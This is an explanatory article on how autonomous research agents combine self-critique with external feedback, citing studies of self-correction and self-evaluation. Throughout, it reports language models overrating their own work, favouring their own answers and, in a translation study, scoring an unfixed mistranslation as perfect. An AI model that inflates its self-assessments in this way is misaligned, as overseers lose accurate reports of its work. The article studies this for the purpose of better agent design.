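# Combining internal reflection with external feedback in autonomous research agents

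## Research agents and their two sources of correction

A research agent is a system that uses a large language model (a program trained to produce text and code) to propose experiments, run them and interpret the results over many steps with little human help. Some research agents work entirely in software, where an experiment may be one changed line in a training program. Others send instructions to laboratory instruments. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) places fully automated research at the far end of a scale of human involvement. Its table of who does what lists quality control for fully automated research as "AI (or none)".

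An agent without a supervisor has two ways of finding its mistakes. One is internal reflection, in which it reviews and criticises its own work. The other is external feedback, which is information it did not produce, such as a test result, a measurement or an outside review. Anyone who builds such an agent has to know which mistakes each source can catch and how to combine the two.

Research agents already do a fair amount of ordinary research. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents finished, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). People at the company still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*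 (2026) describes a larger experiment in autonomy, in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, with code and data, over twelve weeks.

### One trial, step by step

A research agent works in a loop. In each pass, called a trial, it proposes something, runs it, measures the outcome, reflects on it, decides what to do and records what happened. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example. People assembled the apparatus and set its safety limits, and then a team of language-model agents studied defects in diamond. The spins of these defects respond to microwave pulses, and an instrument can read their state with light.

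The agents had derived a mathematical law for the number of calibration measurements needed to predict how the whole collection of spins responds to any sequence of up to L pulses when only the pulses' phases vary. The minimum is L² + 1, or ten for three pulses. The agents proposed to test the law by measuring a set of calibration sequences and predicting the withheld results of four further sequences. An agent acting as principal investigator rejected the first design because ordinary interpolation from its calibration grid already fixed the four answers, so a correct prediction would not have favoured the law over a much simpler method. In the replacement design, the law and the interpolation methods predicted different values. Before any data came in, the agents also wrote down what would count as support, contradiction or an inconclusive run.

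When they ran it, the measurements met all ten accuracy criteria, but two control checks failed. Shifting the phase of every pulse by the same amount should have left the response unchanged, but it did not. The principal investigator classified the run as inconclusive.

The agent running the experiment then reflected on the data and found that the signal had drifted. It had risen by 7.6% over the morning and then jumped by another 2.9% at 11:48, when somebody switched on the laboratory lights. The experiment alternated between two control programs, which sampled the drifting signal at different moments, so measurements that should have matched differed.

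The agents kept the criteria and changed the procedure. A pilot run with faster alternation still failed the controls, but a second pilot, which switched phases inside a single program, passed. The full six-hour rerun then met every criterion and passed every control. The contrast between the four held-back sequences was 40.0 ± 0.4 thousandths of a count per shot. The law had predicted 39.7 ± 1.3, and interpolation had predicted zero.

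The agents exchanged their results as written documents, and an earlier episode in the same project shows why a log matters. Over about 30 hours, the principal investigator rejected 75 proposed research questions. A manager agent reviewed the rejections and found that a few recurring ideas accounted for 52 of 56 fresh proposals. After it listed those ideas as excluded, the next nine proposals covered seven new directions.

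The evaluator in this loop is whatever scores a trial, whether a program, an instrument, a person or a model. In the diamond study, it was the spin measurement together with the preset checks. The critic is the model call that examines a result or a draft and writes a diagnosis. In the diamond study, it traced the drift. The gate is the rule for keeping or undoing a change. The diamond team's gate applied to claims, and any run that failed a control counted as inconclusive, however accurate its predictions. Without such a rule, the critic is free to weigh ten passes against two failures after the fact, and a fluent critic could easily have explained the failures away.

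### Telling the two sources apart

Internal reflection is the agent's critique of its own work or reasoning, written by the same model or a copy of it. External feedback is information about the work that the agent did not write and cannot alter. To count as external feedback, a signal must be able to contradict the agent and must be beyond the agent's power to write. A harsh self-critique contradicts the agent's earlier draft, but the agent wrote it and can write a milder one next time. A message that the computer prints at the end of every run, good or bad, is outside the agent's control, but it can never count against the agent's claim. The failed controls in the diamond study meet both conditions.

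Formal descriptions of agents keep the two apart as well. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write the update of an agent's memory as

Mₜ = μ(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Zₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁)

where M is the memory, O the new observation, Z the agent's own reasoning from the previous step and E the feedback from executing its last action. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agent reasoning, likewise treat "reflective feedback" and "validator-driven feedback" under separate headings. Nothing in the formula makes μ give E more weight than Z, though. In a typical language-model agent both arrive as text in the same prompt, and a confident paragraph of reasoning may well outweigh one line of bad news from a test. Giving the bad news its due weight is the designer's job.

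Review by a second copy of the same model counts as internal reflection, though the case is less clear than a spin measurement. Starting the copy in a fresh conversation helps in one way, because its context excludes the argument that led to the mistake. Mansouri and colleagues gave their agents separate contexts to reduce self-confirmation. But the copy was trained on the same data, so it will probably accept a wrong step that the original accepted.

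Feedback from a different model counts as external if the agent cannot edit the verdict or keep asking until it gets a favourable one, but it is still rather weak. Two language models are likely to have trained on much of the same text, and a reviewing model is often given only the agent's own description of the experiment. Access to the experiment itself helps. Maier concluded that the agents in the 35-laboratory experiment were reliable checkers when they ran the code.

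Tests that an agent writes for its own code combine external feedback with internal reflection. The result of running them is external, since a program can crash even when the agent is convinced it is correct. But the expected answers in the tests come from the agent's own understanding of the problem. If the agent has misread the problem, its program and tests can contain the same mistake, and the tests can pass anyway.

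In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) measured how often such tests mislead. Their agent wrote up to six tests for each programming problem and revised its program until the tests passed. Of the programs that passed the agent's tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, another set. Of the programs that failed the agent's tests, 40% on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP were correct. Shinn and colleagues point out that a false pass does more harm than a false failure, because the agent stops and submits the wrong program. After a false failure, it may still spot the bad test and leave the program alone. Compared with a single attempt by GPT-4, the underlying model, the whole procedure raised the share of correct programs from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval but lowered it from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP.

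The diamond agents also wrote their own criteria, but these caught a bad run. This worked because the agents set the criteria before they had the data and applied them to measurements from an instrument. The agents still used their own judgement to choose the pass mark, but they could no longer change it to fit the result.

### Where these designs came from

The loop is older than language models. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes a laboratory robot that formed hypotheses about the functions of yeast genes, chose experiments to test them, ran the experiments and discarded the hypotheses that conflicted with the data. All of its feedback came from growth experiments on yeast strains with deleted genes. Its way of choosing experiments cut costs threefold compared with always picking the cheapest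 experiment, and a hundredfold compared with picking at random.

Its successor, Adam, searched for the genes responsible for "orphan" enzymes, which biologists believed existed in yeast but had not linked to a gene. *The automation of science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) reports that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 such enzymes, and that its growth curves supported twelve hypotheses for which no earlier evidence existed. The researchers confirmed some of the conclusions by hand, using purified proteins. They also searched the literature and found strong existing evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses. Adam had mistaken the enzymes in those six for orphans because its database was incomplete. Its experiments could not have revealed this mistake, because they measured only yeast growth and the mistake was about what biologists already knew.

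With language models, the critic could write in ordinary prose. Later agents followed three designs from 2023, which differ most in where the feedback comes from.

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it for up to four rounds, with no external feedback. The method did well on tasks such as improving a reply in a conversation, but it barely improved results in mathematics, where the model mostly failed to detect its errors.

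Reflexion uses an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt and a self-reflection model that turns the score and the history of the attempt into a written lesson. The lesson goes into a small memory, usually of one to three entries, which the actor reads before its next attempt. The evaluator varied with the task, and by the test above it was only sometimes external. For questions about Wikipedia articles, it compared the answer with the correct one, which is external feedback. For programming, it used the self-written tests. For a text-based household game, Shinn and colleagues tried the model's own judgement and also a hand-written rule that flagged an attempt if the agent got the same response to the same action for more than three cycles or took more than 30 actions. The rule can detect only that an agent is stuck, but with it the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks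 over repeated attempts.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) has the model consult a tool before it critiques its draft. The tool is Google search for factual questions, a Python interpreter for mathematics and a toxicity-scoring service for offensive text. In Self-Refine, by contrast, the model bases its critique on the task and the draft alone. When Gou and colleagues removed the tools but kept the prompts unchanged, ChatGPT's average gain on factual questions fell from 7.7 points to 2.3 in F1 (a measure of overlap with the correct answer), and an older model's fell from 5.6 to zero. The interpreter made little difference on a set of mathematics problems about tables, where ChatGPT's score rose from 75% to 87% without it and to 89% with it. The toxicity results also call for some caution, since the same service guided the edits and scored the outcome.

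### The division of labour

These designs suggest using external results to detect that something is wrong, and reflection to propose why and what to try next. The most direct early evidence is an experiment in which Shinn and colleagues removed one half of Reflexion at a time and tested it on 50 hard Rust programming problems.

| Version of the agent | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, single attempt | 60% |
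| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Without tests, the agent could not tell a correct program from a faulty one, so it kept making harmful edits. When it had tests but no written reflection, it learned that a program had failed, but its repairs did not address the errors the tests had found. The differences were small, since eight percentage points of 50 problems is four problems. The agent also wrote the tests itself, so only their execution was external. The experiment is consistent with the proposed division of labour but is weak evidence for it.

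The diamond study fits this too. Nothing in the failed controls pointed to the room lights or the alternating programs, so identifying them took reasoning. But the agents had met all ten accuracy criteria, and would have had little reason to look for a problem if the controls had passed. How much an agent must rely on reflection also depends on how many tests it can run. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. An agent that can run only five tests needs better guesses about what to try next than one that can run a thousand.

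The division is not clean, however. The principal investigator in the diamond study rejected the first experimental design by reasoning alone, before any measurements were taken. If the law was right, the flawed experiment's results would have agreed with it, so no measurement would have exposed the flaw.

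## What an agent can correct without outside evidence

An agent can sometimes correct its work just by thinking again, as the principal investigator did in the diamond study, but it can also abandon a right answer. Whether a round of self-critique is worth adding depends on the balance between these effects. Researchers call revision without external feedback intrinsic self-correction. Most of the evidence on it comes from question sets with known answers, where they can count how many answers got better and how many got worse.

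### The break-even point

Suppose an agent answers a set of questions and then reviews every answer. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. A fraction (1 − a)f of all answers goes from wrong to right, and a fraction ab goes from right to wrong. Accuracy therefore changes by

Δ = (1 − a)f − ab

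and the review helps only if

f / b > a / (1 − a)

If an agent starts at 50% accuracy, self-correction improves its accuracy when the rate at which it fixes wrong answers (f) exceeds the rate at which it breaks right ones (b). At 75%, f must be more than three times b, and at 90% more than nine times, because a more accurate agent has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to break.

The same review can therefore raise accuracy on hard problems and lower it on easy ones. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) reports a repair procedure that fixed 43.9% of wrong answers (f) and broke 6.7% of right ones (b) on a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects. At those rates, an initial accuracy of 50% would rise to 68.6%, but one of 99% would fall to 92.8%. The procedure lowers accuracy when the initial accuracy is above f/(f + b),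 or about 87% here. In practice f and b will also shift with task difficulty, so a designer who tunes a critique prompt on hard problems has to measure both rates again on routine ones.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same formula and includes a real case with initial accuracy close to 90%. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, answered 89.3% of a set of yes/no reading questions correctly. When it revised its answers, it fixed 35% of the wrong ones and broke 5.4% of the right ones. The ratio of these rates was 6.4, below the 8.4 needed to break even, so the model fixed 122 answers but broke 159.

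### The first negative results

In 2023, several methods seemed to show that models could correct their own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of these gains depended on correct answers that the experimenters had supplied. On CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when they used the correct labels to decide when it should stop revising. Revision could not turn a right answer into a wrong one, because it stopped once the model was correct. Each request to revise also signaled that the previous answer was wrong, which left the model fewer options to choose from.

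Without the labels, GPT-3.5 fell to 38.1% after one round. Wrong options in this set often look relevant, and the request to review seems to have pushed the model towards a different answer. GPT-4 fell less, from 82.0% to 79.5%. All four models that Huang and colleagues tested lost accuracy after one round, both on these questions and on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems.

Another objection to reviewing an answer is that it takes extra model calls, which could instead be used to generate more first attempts. In one test, three copies of GPT-3.5 debated word problems over two rounds, producing nine responses in all, and reached 83.0% accuracy. A majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. The debate beat a single answer, at 76.7%, but the arguments seem to have added nothing that repeated attempts could not provide more effectively.

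A third finding is the most useful for writing prompts. On a writing task with required content, Self-Refine's critique step spelled out requirements that its first prompt left vague. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8%. Adding self-correction raised the number of calls to seven and lowered the score to 75.1%.

### Where revision does help

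These were 2023 models, and most of the tasks gave them no simple way to check an answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested models from five families or tiers on six benchmarks where a second look was more likely to help. The "Gemini Pro" results combine two versions of the model. Each model answered, reviewed its answer and revised it, with no tools or labels.

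The clearest gains came on SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a formula is true. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires substituting the values. Every model improved, by between 3 and 30 points, and the model that gained 3 points had started at 97%.

The other results were mixed. All five models improved on the open-ended questions in BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, but two did slightly worse on its multiple-choice questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 also got worse at the word game Codenames, where it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and so was hardly reviewing its clues. When the results were pooled across models, revision still improved scores on every benchmark.

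Stav and colleagues report how many answers moved in each direction, which is enough to calculate every term of the formula. The table also includes Zhang's Llama result for comparison.

| Model and task | a | f | b | f/b | Break-even ratio | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | 8.2 | 0.53 | +30.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 0.52 | 0.54 | −0.5 |
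| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 0.16 | 0.12 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 25% | 3.5% | 7.2 | 5.3 | +1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, yes/no reading questions | 89.3% | 35% | 5.4% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |

The first two rows have almost the same initial accuracy. On SAT, Mistral corrected half of its wrong answers and kept nearly all of its right ones because it could distinguish between them. On BBEH, Haiku changed right answers to wrong ones at nearly twice the rate at which it corrected wrong ones, but its accuracy fell only slightly because only 35% of its initial answers were right.

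A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can identify its mistakes. In the third row, which covers a set of expert-level questions called Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku's second answer was right on 23% of the questions it had first got right and 12% of those it had first got wrong, so it was close to answering afresh. Its score still rose slightly because it had so few right answers to lose, although the gain was not statistically significant.

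How easily an answer can be checked seems to explain much of the pattern. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how checkable the BBEH sub-tasks were, and the ratings correlated at 0.65 with the average gain. Because the raters were models, this figure is indicative at best. The study also compared revision only with a single answer and left voting to future work, so the objection about cost remains unanswered.

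Revision had uneven results in Zhang's broader survey, which did not select tasks for how easily answers could be checked. It lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, using 29 open models. These 39 included 20 of the 28 combinations that used the yes/no reading questions. In a separate test on those questions, Zhang compared five ways of asking for a revision. All five lowered average accuracy, including wording that pressed the model to switch its answer, and the neutral wording lowered it least.

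Some of the gains from reflection may come from fixing the format of an answer rather than its content. A model can reason correctly, fail to state its answer in the form the scoring program expects, and then state it properly on the second pass. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates format fixes from changes in content, mostly in models of up to 12 billion parameters, and finds that most of the large apparent gains disappear once format fixes are excluded. A research agent that submits its results through a fixed template would benefit little from such fixes.

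### Why models miss their own mistakes

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it does not apply what it knows. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these causes by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier text, keeping everything else the same. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own text, it had the knowledge and did not use it.

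Tsui measured the blind spot as one minus the ratio of a model's success rate on errors in its own text to its success rate on the same errors in a user's message. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without special training in long reasoning. At that rate, a model that corrects 60% of the errors in a user's message corrects only about 21% of the same errors in its own text.

Training appears to be the cause. In the ordinary fine-tuning datasets that Tsui examined, the typical example contains no word such as "wait" or "however" to signal a change of mind, so models train on polished answers and rarely on examples of someone noticing a mistake. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%. Fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 reasoning examples that included corrections cut it by 76.0%.

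Presenting an agent's own draft as someone else's would probably help only modestly. When Tsui attributed models' real errors to a user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, many of them very simple, so it is not an estimate of how often an agent misses its real errors.

Even when a model looks for errors, it tends to approve its own work. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) tested this by changing only the checker and keeping the candidate answers, the prompt and the decision rule fixed. The model that had written the solutions judged them correct an order of magnitude more often than an independent checker did. This leniency was enough to make self-checking a net loss, and it can compound over many trials.

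Tyen and colleagues instead distinguished finding a mistake from repairing it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to simple tasks such as sorting words, with the first wrong step, if any, marked in each. GPT-4, the best of the five models they tested, located the mistake (or correctly reported that there was none) 52.9% of the time. Human annotators without special expertise agreed with each other almost perfectly.

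They then gave PaLM 2, the model that had written the solutions, the true location of each mistake, and it rewrote the solution from that step. Depending on the task, this fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers and made at most 11% of the right ones wrong, though the second figure is rough because four of the five tasks had only 45 right answers each. Rewriting from a random step fixed only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers, so most of the benefit came from having the correct location. In simulations, the location had to be correct roughly 60% to 70% of the time for gains to outweigh losses on most tasks.

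A test that reports which line or control failed is much more useful to a research agent than one that reports only failure. A guessed location, however, can be worse than none. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked three older models to locate their own errors in word problems and then used the guesses as hints. GPT-3.5's repair rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5%, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29.1% to 12.8%. DeepSeek's rose, but only from five of 30 errors repaired to eight.

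Li also noticed that DeepSeek, by far the most accurate of the three models, repaired the smallest share of its errors without hints. Li argues that a strong model has already eliminated its calculation slips, so its remaining errors come from misreading the problem or choosing the wrong approach. The models' own labels fit this explanation, since calculation made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. The explanation is plausible, but 30 errors labelled by the model that made them are not enough to settle it. If Li is right, better agents have both a higher break-even ratio and a lower f.

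### The gap between generating and verifying

Self-critique assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this with the generation-verification gap. They had a model write 128 answers to each question and score each one, then kept only the answers with high enough scores. The gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of the whole set.

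A short calculation shows when the gap is positive. Suppose that, on one question, a share a of the model's answers is right. The model approves right answers with probability t and wrong answers with probability w. The accuracy among approved answers is then

at / (at + (1 − a)w)

which is greater than a whenever t is greater than w. With a = 50%, t = 90% and w = 60%, accuracy rises to 60%. With a = 90% and the same lenient critic, it rises to 93%.

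This requirement is much easier to meet than the break-even ratio for revision. If a critic choosing among finished answers rejects a correct one, other correct ones usually remain, but a critic that triggers a rewrite may cause the agent to lose its only correct answer. An agent with a mediocre critic may therefore do better to draft several experimental plans and choose between them than to keep rewriting one. Choosing between drafts doesn't help when they all contain the same mistake.

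The size of the gap depends on the task. Song and colleagues found almost no gap on factual questions, where a model with 72 billion parameters answered 41% correctly and filtering its answers changed that by less than one point. This makes sense because a model that doesn't know a fact has nothing to check its answer against. On small Sudoku puzzles, the same model gave the right solution 8.8% of the time, and filtering added 17 points. Smaller models in the same family gained nothing, even though a person can easily check a finished Sudoku, so having easily checked answers helps only when the model itself can do the checking.

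Song and colleagues also paired different models as writer and checker. A more capable checker widened the gap, and a more capable writer narrowed it, because the writer's errors were harder to spot.

### What newer training has changed

Since late 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer and often stop to re-examine it. Tsui found a small blind spot in these models, and sometimes a negative one. But their re-examination rarely changes the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight such models wrote after their first candidate answer on five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the answer the model already had. The reflections took up between 17% and 48% of the text and added between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

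The newer models change right answers to wrong ones much less often than GPT-3.5 did, so b is much lower, but they still seldom correct wrong answers, so f remains small. When Kang and colleagues trained models on examples with more reflection, accuracy rose by about four points, and nearly all of the rise came from better first answers. Their count excludes corrections a model makes before its first answer, so it probably understates the overall effect of reflection.

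Training a model to solve problems does not reliably make it better at checking solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one version of each of three small models to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge its own solutions. They then tested how well each version judged another model's solutions. Training on solving moved the smallest model's judging accuracy from 45.6% to 46.0% and lowered the middle one's from 59.8% to 55.2%. Training on judging raised them to 62.3% and 65.7%. The versions trained only to judge also solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them.

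The strongest case for trained self-critique is a system that writes mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that their proof writer tended to judge its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They then based about three quarters of its reward on the proof and one quarter on its self-assessment, which had to predict the verifier's score and describe real flaws. Under this scheme, admitting that a proof was faulty earned more than falsely claiming it was correct. After this training, repeated rounds of self-review improved the proofs substantially. With a much larger search, in which the model checked each candidate proof 64 times, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

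That self-critique uses no external feedback when the agent runs, but it depends on earlier feedback, because Shao and colleagues trained the verifier on proofs that mathematicians had graded. Most experimental research has no comparable set of graded examples, and an agent that assesses its own proofs honestly may not be as honest when it interprets a noisy measurement.

Ordinary prompting also works better than it did in 2023, at least on hard problems. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026), four recent models averaged 42.2% on 170 mathematics problems on the first attempt, 45.9% after a plain request to reflect and 50.3% with Self-Refine. The result depends on the procedure as well as the model, since one of the four, DeepSeek V4-Pro, lost 1.2 points with the plain request and gained 12.4 with Self-Refine. At a starting accuracy of 42%, the break-even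 ratio is only 0.73, so these gains are a poor guide to what the same prompts would do on work that the agent already gets right nine times out of ten.

### What to leave to self-critique

Self-critique works best when the agent already has all the information it needs for the check. The clearest case is explicit constraints, where the agent can compare its plan with the compute budget, the permitted range of an instrument or an instruction to change only one variable at a time. As with the writing task above, these requirements should be in the first prompt. The review should then check them one by one, because a general request to look for problems encourages the agent to report some whether or not they exist.

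An agent can also reasonably try to correct its own arithmetic, since a second pass tends to fix slips in calculation. If it can run code, it should still do so, because the computed result provides external feedback with almost no extra effort. In *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, the language model selects what to check and mathematical software does the exact computation.

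Their procedure is also a good example of how to check consistency and completeness. It first works backwards, putting the proposed answer into the problem's original conditions to see whether they hold. This can expose a wrong answer without following the argument that led to it. It then works forwards through the main claims, checking whether each follows from the ones before and whether the solution covers every case. An answer must pass both checks, and if the model revises it, both must be run again. Averaged over seven model settings, the method scored 13.5 points higher than the best published alternative, though some of that gain is surely due to the software tools.

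In the backward check, a research agent might examine whether the proposed experiment could distinguish the hypothesis from its simplest rival. The experiment proposed in the diamond study could not, and the principal investigator caught the flaw. In the forward check, the agent might examine whether the numbers in the summary match those in the log, whether the conclusion follows from them and whether it ran every control it had listed.

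Before making such a review routine, a designer should estimate f and b on past tasks with known outcomes. This takes many tasks, because a good agent makes few errors. In Li's study, DeepSeek made only 30 errors on 500 problems and repaired five of them, so its true repair rate could be anywhere between 6% and 35%. Until there are enough cases, the cautious policy is to keep the original answer unless the critique identifies the specific constraint, sum or step that fails.

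An agent needs an outside source to check questions of fact. Its model may lack information about whether a material has a certain property or whether another group has already run the experiment, and when the agent reviews its answer, it draws only on the same memory. The robot scientist Adam made a factual mistake like this about the orphan enzymes, and it took a literature search to find it.

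## How errors grow when an agent grades its own progress

If an agent wrongly approves a single answer, the error affects only that answer, but in a research loop each trial builds on the last, so an error can affect later trials too. Suppose an agent trying to improve a training program removes some of the training data, misreads the result as an improvement and keeps the change. The critic is the same model, so it accepts the agent's interpretation. The agent then logs that the removed data were harmful and spends the next ten trials looking for more data to remove. It may run each of those trials carefully, but it chose them all because of the original misreading.

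The process starts with self-evaluation bias, a model's tendency to overrate its own work. This bias becomes a problem when the agent overrates bad work more than good work and uses the scores to decide what to keep. A constant bias would do little harm, since an agent that adds two points to every score still ranks its drafts correctly.

### Shared blind spots

A critic is most likely to miss the errors it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a model grading another model marks a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer. Graders therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer.

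A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the author and the critic each get a share p of questions wrong, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. When the author is wrong, the chance that the critic is wrong too is

p + ρ(1 − p)

If errors were independent and p = 20%, the critic would be wrong about 20% of the author's mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine different models. At that correlation, the critic would be wrong about 51% of the author's mistakes. If the critic is a copy of the author, the correlation ρ is probably much closer to one.

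Adding critics helps less than it seems to. k critics with correlation ρ are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes, which is 2.2 for the nine models. At the same correlation, any number of critics would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas we would expect less than one such case if their errors were independent.

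### Whether models favour their own text

A model might also rate a text highly because it wrote the text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between pairs of summaries without being told who wrote them. When two models judged the same pairs, the rates at which they preferred their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so at least one of them chose its own too often.

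GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing. The better a fine-tuned model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. The researchers consider this evidence, though not proof, that recognition causes the preference.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses objective measures of answer quality to test when models are right to prefer their own answers. Much of the preference in capable models was justified, because they often did write the better answer. But when stronger models got an answer wrong, they favoured it more strongly than weaker models favoured their own wrong answers.

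A model may choose its own wrong answer more or less by chance rather than out of favouritism, because a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to judge solutions to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, and counting only the extra preference for the judge's own answer as bias. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

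After the control, the self-preference in summarisation disappeared completely. On one of the two news datasets that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries a 47% chance of being better, 23 percentage points lower than it gave other models' inferior summaries. Some larger models still showed a real bias. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers 65% of the time, and 23 percentage points of that remained after the control.

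The reason a research agent misjudges its own work matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the only problem were that the agent favours its own work, any other model could judge instead, but if the question is too hard for the agent, another model of similar ability will do little better. Roytburg and colleagues' results suggest that difficulty is the larger part of the problem.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, finds that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the author's identity made little difference, and judges gave a similar boost to answers from other models in their own family. Shared beliefs would explain these results at least as well as favouritism would.

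There is clearer evidence that a model's ratings of its own work depend on where in the conversation it gives them. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) asked models to fix software bugs and rate the fixes, then ran the software's tests. When a model rated its fix in a fresh conversation, it gave a working fix a higher rating than a failing one 99% of the time. That figure fell to 89% when the model rated the fix in the same reply that contained it, and to 92% when it did so in the following turn. The bias is harmful because it mostly raised the ratings of fixes that did not work.

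The bias appeared when the code was in one of the model's own turns in the conversation. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. Designers can easily miss this bias, because the models still told good fixes from bad ones 99% of the time when the code came from another model. Designers should therefore test a critic on the agent's own output, in the format the loop will use.

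### Selecting for what the score overrates

When an agent scores its drafts and keeps the best one, it selects partly for quality and partly for mistakes in its scoring. In the simplest model, each draft's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two vary independently along bell curves with variances σ²_q and σ²_e. Of the gain in score from choosing the best draft, the share that is real is

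σ²_q / (σ²_q + σ²_e)

If the standard deviation of the errors is twice that of quality, only a fifth of the gain is real. The highest-scoring of 32 drafts would then score about 4.6 standard deviations of quality above average but be only 0.9 better. Selection still helps, but the scores overstate the agent's progress by a factor of five. When the drafts no longer differ in quality, the whole gain is error.

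*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found the same growth in overrating when models translated Yoruba sentences into English and chose among their translations by scoring them. Llama 2 7B overrated its translations by an average of 8.8 points on a 25-point scale when it made only one per sentence, and by 20.9 points when it kept the one it scored highest out of 32.

Xu and colleagues also had models rewrite their translations repeatedly, keeping a rewrite only if the model's own score improved. A perfect translation scored zero, and each major error subtracted five points. One Yoruba sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. GPT-4's translation described four non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes. A human and GPT-4 both scored this translation at −11.

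In its two rewrites, GPT-4 changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently", and made similar changes elsewhere, but left the mistranslation in place. The human scores were −12 and −11. GPT-4's own scores were −10 and then zero, meaning it finally judged the translation perfect.

The same thing happened on average over ten rounds. GPT-4 overrated its Yoruba translations by 8.1 points at first and 14.6 by the end, and Gemini's overrating grew from 9.6 to 17.6, while human scores showed no measurable improvement. These figures come from 50 sentences annotated by one graduate student, although an automatic quality measure agreed with them. Automatic measures of fluency did rise, and the models had scored this added fluency as accuracy.

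GPT-4 fixed the sentence about the mice when it had better feedback. Xu and colleagues replaced its self-critique with a program that compared each draft with a correct translation and reported the location, severity and type of each error, but did not supply the right words. The human score rose from −11 to −2 and then to −1. Because the program had access to a correct translation, this result shows what very good feedback can do, and most research agents will have to work with worse feedback.

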